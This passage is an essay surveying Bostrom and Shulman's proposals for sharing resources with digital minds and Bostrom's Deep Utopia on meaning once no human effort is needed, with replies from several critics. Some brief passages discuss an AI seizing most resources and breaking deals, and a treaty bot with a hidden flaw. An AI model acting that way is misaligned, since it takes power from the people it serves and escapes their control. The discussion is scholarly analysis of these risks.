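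Wealth could make the problem worse. People tend to first satisfy the wants that level off, then use what is left on wants that don't, such as owning more galaxies or making more copies of themselves. They might settle for a comfortable life if they bargained before they were rich, but would hold out for galaxies if they bargained afterwards. This favours an early agreement, but Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making too many specific, permanent choices early. They suggest not creating minds whose preferences strongly conflict with everyone else's. That could prevent some new conflicts, but it wouldn't settle existing ones between humans.

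### Prohibitions and threats

Dividing resources doesn't satisfy people who want something not to happen anywhere. Someone who believes that creating artificial minds is gravely wrong gains nothing from owning a galaxy if the other galaxies are full of such minds. For that person, Policy C would be almost as bad as Policy B.

*No Easy Eutopia*, another of the *Better Futures* essays, illustrates the problem with numbers. It considers a view on which the value of good things has an upper limit, one flourishing star system gets at least halfway to that limit, and bad things count separately on the same scale. If a civilisation filled 10²² star systems and one part in 10²² of what it made was bad, the bad part would amount to one star system, enough to cancel at least half of the greatest possible good.

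Prohibitions differ in how much they require people to give up. Shulman and Bostrom note that humanity can thrive without creating superhumanly miserable lives, so nearly everyone could accept a ban on them. A ban on digital minds, however, would deprive a total utilitarian of almost everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that under majority rule, most people might forbid something they value little but a minority values highly.

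Threats could also destroy much of the value that bargaining creates. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Even if he gives in, he may think the world is worse than if she had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, on views that give bad things more weight than good ones, the harm from carrying out threats could outweigh the gains from trade even if only a small share of resources went to it. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, so they may lose resources to those who make them.

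Bostrom and Shulman accept that AI may help less with reaching agreements than with enforcing them, since bargainers may use extortion and brinkmanship. They suggest that AI could discourage these tactics by letting parties make credible commitments. But it would also make threats more credible, so the benefit depends on cooperative parties committing first or on a law against extortion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends strengthening moral tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance, so that groups with different values get used to settling disputes by compromise.

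### Keeping the deal

Shulman and Bostrom say it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to stop one group from harming the other later. Digital minds would soon outnumber humans and think much faster. If wars and seizures of property kept happening at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime.

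Their main answer is to create a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. *Propositions* adds "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two rivals could build one together, but the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it. The less skilled side could instead design the bot, if it is able to, and let the other side inspect it.

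One critic argued that the logic of policy C applies even without super-beneficiaries. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could take 99.99 per cent of the resources and leave humans the rest, and both sides would get nearly everything they wanted. The critic objected that nobody knows how to make such a deal and be sure the AI would keep it. Humans may cooperate largely because none of them is overwhelmingly powerful, and they have seldom dealt fairly with weaker animals. The critic also thought the proposals relied too much on human ideas such as rights and compensation, since an AI that shared its makers' goals completely would have no separate interests to compensate.

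Bostrom replied that *Propositions* was the working outline of an abandoned book, meant to cover a wide range of scenarios. He agreed that analogies with humans probably work poorly here, but thought that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not solve the problem of enforcement, and without a solution policy C has little practical value to humans.

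### Designing minds to consent

Creating digital minds that will reliably support human privileges raises its own moral problem. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. By that standard, designing digital minds to accept a small share of resources looks uncomfortably like engineering children to be obedient.

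They answer that parents can leave a child's genes to chance, but programmers may have no such default, because they must give an AI some preferences. They add that an engineered child might have deeper desires that conflict with the implanted ones, whereas designers might be able to make a digital mind more unified, or add respect for humans lightly enough to cause no inner conflict.

The second answer is stronger than the first. Having to choose doesn't entitle designers to choose whatever benefits them. Bostrom and Shulman say that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, and that we should try not to create a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its own creation. For minds that live well, they compare human privileges to the protection that societies already give minorities with expensive needs, and they list the elderly, white rhinos and the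 British royal family as examples.

### From public policy to cosmic norms

The 2018 version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* applies similar reasoning to governments. Bostrom and colleagues ask how superintelligence should shift people's priorities from wherever they now stand, without defending one theory of justice. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map that assigns a direction to every point.

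They arrive at three aims for allocation, including universal benefit and continuity. *Universal benefit* means that everyone alive at the transition gets a share, because everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if the transition goes wrong, so fairness requires that she gain if it goes well. *Continuity* means enough stability to keep agreements in force and to prevent an extreme concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power.

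*Epsilon-magnanimity* means satisfying a wide range of values once doing so takes only a minute fraction of resources. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 per cent of it could give everyone $40,000 a year. If a state were extremely rich, raising its foreign aid from 0.1 to 10 per cent might matter much less than raising it from nothing to 0.1 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues limit this aim to values that face little objection apart from the resources they require, so it doesn't cover the prohibitions that cause trouble for policy C.

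They also give a selfish reason to agree early. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most people should want insurance, since they would prefer guaranteed control over their own life to a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives. This reason weakens as the likely winners become easier to identify.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* extends the idea of accommodation beyond Earth. Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation in which we live, or gods. If they have shared norms, he thinks we have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that respects them. A good "cosmic citizen" might keep some resources for its own purposes, but it wouldn't insist on its own formula for dividing the rest, such as one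 vote per civilisation or one per unit of energy.

This proposal is much harder to act on than policy C, because nobody knows whether the host exists or what its norms are. Bostrom expects superintelligence to be better at working out those norms, and in the meantime he recommends humility. He also suggests that it might be technically easier to build an AI whose goals could be satisfied with modest resources than one fully aligned with human wishes. The host might welcome such an AI because it would leave more for others, but humans would still depend on the AI being willing to leave them a share.

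## What could make life good when no effort is needed

A large share of the cosmic endowment would do people little good unless they could use it to live well. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) imagines such a life in a letter to a present-day human from one of their possible future selves. The future self also speaks for people not yet born and artificial persons not yet made, and asks the reader to help bring them all into existence. On a person-affecting view, the reader has reason to become the happy future self but no comparable reason to create the others.

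### Three transformations

The letter-writer asks humans to change themselves in three ways, mainly through technology. The first is to secure life by attacking the causes of early death, above all ageing, and later by moving their minds to something more durable than flesh. The second is to expand cognition, partly because they will need more insight to work out how to proceed, and partly because a larger mind can hold more that is worth having. Someone without an ear for music cannot tell what they are missing, and humans may likewise be unable to perceive other kinds of beauty. The third is to elevate well-being by removing the causes of suffering from the brain and making far greater pleasure possible.

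To suggest what this would be like, the letter-writer asks the reader to remember their best moment, perhaps one of love or sudden understanding, and says it is no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. This claim rests on the word of a fictional character, though Shulman and Bostrom's later argument that evolution probably made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures gives it some support. The case for change doesn't require experiences so far beyond our own. Someone who has had ten wonderful hours in their life would be much better off with one every day, even if none of the new hours surpassed the original ten.

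The letter-writer describes utopia as a kind of life, made by putting together the good moments that people now have only occasionally, rather than a location or a form of social organisation. The writer offers no blueprint or timetable for reaching it, and warns that pursuing it may bring out the worst in people. Because every emotion has a function, careless attempts to remove suffering could also damage the mind. The writer therefore recommends going slowly with "paradise-engineering" until humans are wise enough to do it well, but also defines guilt as knowing that people could have created utopia sooner.

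Andy Miah, who writes on the ethics of human enhancement, replied in the same journal issue with *Letter to Utopia* (2008). In an earlier draft, *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (2007), Miah says that he and his partner have grown closer through hardship, and that he can't easily separate the bliss from it. He would gladly do without kidney stones but would want to keep difficulties like those of raising a child. He also asks how humans would know when they were wise enough to begin, and where the utopians can go next if they have already arrived.

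In his postscript, Bostrom describes a second letter, apparently from the utopians' successors, saying that everything has gone wrong and that humans should ignore the first. The joke has a serious point, since a letter from an imaginary future can make that future attractive without making it more likely. The example of raising a child is harder to answer, because part of what makes the hardship worthwhile is that the child needs the parent. In his later book, Bostrom asks what would happen if the child no longer needed the parent.

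### From unemployment to deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that humanity has developed superintelligence safely, governs it well and has reached technological maturity. The book is a week of lectures by a fictional older Bostrom, with students who interrupt and argue. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he said that the book doesn't defend a thesis and that he isn't trying to sell utopia. He wants the book to prepare people who may one day have to decide what the future should be like.

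He distinguishes two ways machines could make people redundant. *Shallow redundancy* means machines do all paid work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would grow several times richer and scarcely need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25 per cent less and have taken most of the gains as extra consumption. Some of that consumption is driven by a desire for status, which growth can't satisfy for everyone because only one person can own the world's largest yacht. But wanting more money would not keep people in work if AI did every job better and more cheaply.

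Bostrom regards this as the easier problem. He proposes a leisure culture in which schools would teach people to enjoy conversation, art, nature and games instead of training them to be useful. Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and value in human life are tied to work. Yet children and retired people often live well without jobs. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) notes a common response that people can find elsewhere what work gives them, often in better activities. That response assumes that something outside work will still be worth doing.

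*Deep redundancy* threatens that assumption. In a *post-instrumental condition*, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, even a private one. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of exercise, which would be unnecessary if tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept. Parenting is a more troubling case. If a machine could be a perfect substitute parent, Bostrom writes, you might be "slightly harming your child" whenever you did the job yourself. People could also edit their own minds at will, so they would not need to do anything to feel satisfied.

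Suppose that Anna wants to learn Italian, which would take her 1,000 hours of study. Today she would study so that she could talk to her neighbours in Naples, read Dante, keep her mind sharp, enjoy the classes and feel proud of herself at the end. At technological maturity, a machine could edit her brain overnight so that she woke up fluent, and other edits would keep her mind sharp. She would no longer need to study to talk to her neighbours, read Dante or stay sharp.

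A machine could also produce the enjoyment and the pride directly, but it couldn't produce the fact that Anna had learned Italian through her own efforts. If she cares about that fact for its own sake, and not only because effort used to be the way to become fluent, she still has a reason to study. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review by Ginevra Davis, describes Bostrom applying this kind of test to shopping, exercise and learning, and finding that much of what people think they value for itself is partly a means to something else.

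### Five rings of defence

Bostrom answers with "five rings of defence" against futility, a phrase that Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes from the book. Each ring adds something the earlier ones lack. The table applies them to Anna.

| Ring | What it adds | What Italian could still offer Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling good | Bliss at the sound of every sentence |
| Experience texture | Something worth enjoying, such as beauty or truth | Reading Dante with a finer ear than any living critic has |
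| Autotelic activity | Doing things for their own sake | Talking in Italian for hours because she likes it |
| Artificial purpose | A goal that people set themselves, with rules | Becoming fluent within a year without brain editing |
| Sociocultural entanglement | Purposes that come from other people and traditions | Learning from a grandmother who wants to teach her |

Bostrom admits there is little to say intellectually about pleasure, but thinks it may be the most important item on the list. He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they could try what a mature civilisation could offer. On its own, though, pleasure allows a life like that of an addict who lies on a filthy mattress, feeling wonderful and doing nothing else. Adding experience texture removes much of the squalor. Some traditional ideas of heaven consist of just pleasure and experience texture,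 since the blessed contemplate God's perfect goodness and feel joy at it.

Unlike those two rings, autotelic activities, which are done for their own sake, require people to do something. Some of them stay rewarding however often they are repeated. Bostrom points out that a person might exhaust Shakespeare after some decades of study, but their 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

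Artificial purpose brings back effort and the chance of failure. People in utopia could set themselves goals that rule out technological shortcuts, just as a golfer aims to get the ball into the hole with a club and wouldn't count carrying it there by hand. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, notes that mountaineers already climb Everest even though a helicopter could take them to the top.

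Alexander reads the rings as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Some will accept a life of art, and others will want a challenge, such as golf. The strictest want to make a difference, and golf won't satisfy them because getting the ball in the hole doesn't improve the world.

### Tasks that no machine can take over

The fifth ring is Bostrom's answer to the strictest group. He imagines that A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and that B wishes A would do a certain thing unaided. A machine can't do it for A, because that wouldn't fulfill B's wish. For example, if Anna's grandmother wants to spend the winter teaching her Italian, an overnight brain edit would make Anna fluent but leave her grandmother's wish unfulfilled.

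Alexander finds this solution "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person pledges to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, and edits their own brain if necessary to make the misery real. The climber then has someone to save, and the person who made the pledge has helped by giving the climber a purpose. Bostrom concedes that his example of A and B is "a bit hokey", but thinks subtler versions are common. For example, a wedding guest who gets an AI to write their speech may disappoint the couple even if the speech is excellent, and a religious community that builds robots to perform its rituals isn't continuing them.

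The contrived cases differ from the others in why the wish exists. If B adopted it only to keep A busy, B could delete it, because people in this world can edit their minds. Both would then be free, and nothing of value would be lost except the purpose itself. The grandmother has her own reasons for wanting the winter lessons. She may enjoy Anna's company, or want to hand on the language as her mother did. Asking her to edit away the wish would be an insult, so that option is ruled out on moral grounds even though the technology exists.

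Promises and the wishes of the dead give people even firmer purposes. If Anna promised her grandmother that she would learn the language from the old family letters, and her grandmother has since died, nobody can release Anna from the promise. If everyone simply invented tasks for everyone else, people would have plenty to do but no more purpose than the members of a golf club. So the fifth ring offers real purposes, but only when people have reasons for their wishes beyond giving each other something to do.

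It is less clear that such purposes could fill a life of thousands of years. Bostrom replies that people would notice many more of them. He compares what he calls "quiet values" to stars, which the sun hides during the day. At present, pain and injustice rightly take most of our attention. With those gone, people could give more weight to honouring their ancestors, or to the shape of their lives as something like a work of art. It matters who made a work of art and how, so this too might call for people's own effort. Alexander replies that the strictest critics would still lack some things, such as a unique contribution that changes many living people's lives. He adds that most people don't make one now either.

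### Interest, purpose and meaning

Bostrom also divides the vague worry that utopia would be empty into separate worries about interest, fulfilment, richness, purpose and meaning. One of his examples shows that a life can have some of these qualities while lacking others. Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, has rewired his mind to delight in carving chair legs, and is still delighted after carving hundreds of thousands of them.

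Peer's life is boring even though he never feels bored. *Interest*, in this sense, belongs to the life and not to the feelings of the person living it, so brain editing cannot guarantee it. *Fulfilment* is roughly realising one's potential, and Peer leaves most of his abilities unused. *Richness* is the variety and depth of what a life contains, and his contains little besides making chair legs. He comes closer to having a *purpose*, which Bostrom describes as something worthwhile that takes sustained effort and draws on a person's different abilities. Peer makes the effort, but it is doubtful whether another chair leg is worthwhile, and *meaning* would require even more than purpose does.

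A very long life might stop being interesting, because a person could run out of new things to discover. Bostrom says that a toy xylophone probably taught you more at the age of one, relative to what you already knew, than any lecture can now. He thinks a life without further growth could still be like a kaleidoscope, with fixed rules and endlessly changing patterns. How interesting a life is also depends on the scale at which we judge it. According to ToSummarise's *New Book Summary*, Bostrom thinks that anyone's contribution looks tiny beside everything in the cosmos, but that this doesn't matter at smaller scales. If Anna translates a Neapolitan poem, her translation may add nothing to the literature of a galaxy and still be the most interesting event of the month for her friends.

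Bostrom calls his own account of meaning "encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose must be encompassing, meaning that it can absorb or direct much of a person's life, and transcendental, meaning that the reason for pursuing it comes from beyond the person's everyday concerns. As Kirkus Reviews quotes him, someone who declares the meaning of their life tells us "what they stand for, and what they are ultimately up to". Peer's carving is encompassing, but no reason for it comes from beyond Peer. A nun who devotes her life to God meets both conditions if her faith is true. Anna might meet them too if she spent centuries keeping her grandmother's dialect alive because her community's tradition called for people to speak it.

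The philosopher Thaddeus Metz sets a stricter standard. On his theory, as Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines do everything better, people in utopia seem not to meet that standard. Bostrom answers that they could still love and appreciate the good, with better opportunities to do so than we have, and asks why that shouldn't be enough.

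Ordinary judgements partly support each side. A doctor who cures a thousand patients seems to have done something that a person who admires medicine in a world without disease has not, which favours Metz. But we wouldn't call a doctor's life meaningless if she worked devotedly through an epidemic and all her patients died, so meaning can't depend on results alone. Metz's test may also be easier to pass than it seems. If a living tradition has value and only people can continue it, then Anna produces value by speaking the dialect. Her contribution would be small compared with curing a disease, and a follower of Metz could reasonably say that lives in utopia would have some meaning, but less than the best lives today.

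### How much pleasure makes up for lost meaning?

Bostrom's optimism partly rests on the idea that utopian lives could be so good in other ways that they would make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh these other goods against meaning. Suppose, using invented scores, that a life in utopia gets 100 points for enjoyment and 10 for meaning, while a good life today gets 10 and 50. If the points count equally, the utopian life is better, by 110 to 60. Today's life is better only if a point of meaning is worth more than 2.25 points of enjoyment. But if a good life needs at least 20 points of meaning, no amount of enjoyment can make the utopian life good. Bostrom's argument gives no basis for choosing between adding up the points and requiring a minimum of meaning.

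Hammerton also says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and Metz (2015), in *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism*, replies to 13 critics of his own. Bostrom can fairly reply that he set out to explore the subject and not to prove a theory, but someone deciding whether to aim for such a future would still need a final answer.

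### Would these lives still be recognisable?

Alexander doubts that some of the proposed purposes would still be worthwhile given perfect knowledge. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, there would be little point in holding the contest. If everyone had artificial bodies, the richest might simply buy the best one. Organisers could insist on identical bodies, but then only effort and luck would separate the competitors. These problems matter more to champions and spectators than to amateurs, since most amateur marathon runners already know they won't win.

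Religion faces a similar difficulty. A superintelligence might show which religion is true, leaving no room for faith, or show that none of them is. Some people would probably still observe religious customs, since many already keep festivals for their families' sake without believing in God.

Alexander's larger complaint is that Bostrom fills the book with stories but sets none of them in utopia. He isn't sure he could write a utopian story himself in which outsiders would recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful. ToSummarise reports a partial reply from the book, which is that people want good lives, even if those lives would make dull stories. But Alexander also finds it hard to imagine how the parts of such a world would fit together, and this reply doesn't help with that.

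He is most enthusiastic about an idea that Bostrom mentions only briefly, zones where people could live without utopian technology and face real danger. If a climber there fell into a crevasse and begged for rescue, saving her would show that the danger was never real, but the alternative would be to let her die when a machine could save her instantly. Bostrom doesn't say which rule he would choose.

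The economist Robin Hanson is more interested in what vastly more capable beings would do than in what someone like Bostrom would do among them, and he doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. Davis similarly objects that a world where anyone can redesign themselves would mostly contain beings who are no longer human. Hanson also thinks the book reflects the values of academics in rich Western countries, with little about honour or having countless descendants, which have mattered enormously in other cultures.

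Bostrom accepts that life in a solved world would differ greatly from ours and might require people to give up some of their values. He still thinks someone will have to decide what to aim for, starting from something like present values. He suggests asking about the best trajectory instead of the best final state, which answers Miah's question about where the utopians go next. He also described the change as gradual in the 2008 letter, like a baby growing into an adult. But if each generation gladly accepts another change to its own mind, the last might live in a way the first would have refused.
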